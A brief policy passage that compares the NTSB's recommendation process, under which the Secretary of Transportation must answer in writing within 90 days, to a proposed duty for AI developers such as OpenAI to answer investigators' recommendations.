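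The NTSB issues recommendations but cannot order repairs. When it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty would be easy to impose on AI developers. OpenAI would then have had to explain by the autumn which of the investigators' recommendations it rejected, though the investigators would first have needed permission to make recommendations.
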